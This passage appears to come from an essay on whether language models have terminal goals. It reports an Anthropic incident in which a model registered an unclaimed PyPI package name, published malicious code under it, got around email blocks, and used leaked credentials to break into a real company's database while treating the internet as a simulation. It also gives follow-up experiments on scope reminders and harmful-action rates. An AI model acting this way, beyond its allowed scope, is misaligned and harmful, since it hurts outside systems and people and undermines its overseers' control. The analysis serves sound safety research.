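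The model read that one of the fictional company's users would regularly install a certain software package. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, so the model decided to publish malicious code under that name and wait. It needed an email address to register, and tried many providers. It also searched for a phone number, and for cryptocurrency to pay for one, before it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

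After about 1,400 actions, the model published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. The model pursued instrumental goals skilfully and persistently, but it judged its situation very poorly. It kept describing the internet as an elaborate simulation and treated the security scanners that examined its package as actors in the exercise.

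Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after only 1 in 100 of its actions. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the copies were asked directly, while the original often did not mention whether the evidence was real. Even so, the gap suggests that the model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently once it had committed to a plan.

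This resembles the entanglement of beliefs and values that Taylor expects in limited agents. If a planner kept beliefs and values separate, its estimate of whether the internet was real would not depend on what it wanted to do there. But the model may not have written what its internal states represented. It admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when told that its answer was a private note, and 13 per cent otherwise.

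The model's actions hardly changed even when it acknowledged evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic reran it from just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went beyond the exercise in about 45 per cent of them. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of the runs.

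Anthropic found no sign that Claude Mythos 5 had any goal beyond its assigned task, and no attempt to hide what it was doing. Its pursuit of the secret text is compatible with wanting to complete whatever task it is given, or with simply continuing what it had been doing. The behavior does not establish that the model had a terminal goal of its own or did not care whom it hurt.

One experiment supports the last explanation. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns after reading it. An agent with a stable ranking of outcomes would have little reason to give the same instruction less weight a few steps later. The model's behaviour looks more like continuing what it was already doing than pursuing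 a goal.

Its skill also did not make its recklessness unavoidable. In a simulated version of the incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so the test may not predict how they would behave on real systems. Anthropic suspects that changes in how it trains its models explain the improvement.

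### Do these models have terminal goals at all?

A terminal goal should affect what an agent works for and should not change with the kind of document the agent is writing. The preferences that researchers have measured in language models mostly fail one or both of these tests. These preferences are too regular to be noise, but regularity alone does not make them goals.

A model might instead have a single, very general terminal goal, such as doing what the user asks. It would then resemble a goal-conditioned policy, and the request to retrieve a secret text would be the input that set Claude Mythos 5's goal. But momentum and habit could produce the same behaviour without that terminal goal, and models also refuse some requests.

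Anthropic's comparison of a model to an author suggests that the goals may belong to the character the model is playing. The "toxic persona" feature fits this idea, since fine-tuning on bad advice may mainly have changed which character answers. That would explain why the values changed so quickly while the skill remained, just as an author can switch from a kind narrator to a cruel one without forgetting how to write. But an author also has goals apart from the characters' goals, and nobody has shown that a language model does.

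In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) takes seriously the possibility that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such drives to lead to disaster in more powerful systems. Carlsmith is less worried, at least about systems of intermediate ability, because he thinks safety depends mainly on a model's attitude toward particular actions, such as deceiving people or seizing power. A model that reliably refuses to do these things could be safe even if its idea of a good future is odd. He accepts that alien drives make a model's behavior harder to predict in unfamiliar situations, and that relying on them in machines smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

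Aversions of this kind could explain why models wrote worse for a harmful cause but no better for a preferred one. Carlsmith would like developers to avoid giving models long-term goals beyond those needed to follow instructions safely. If they succeed, the orthogonality thesis will hardly apply to the highly capable systems they build, because those systems will have no independent terminal goal for their intelligence to serve.
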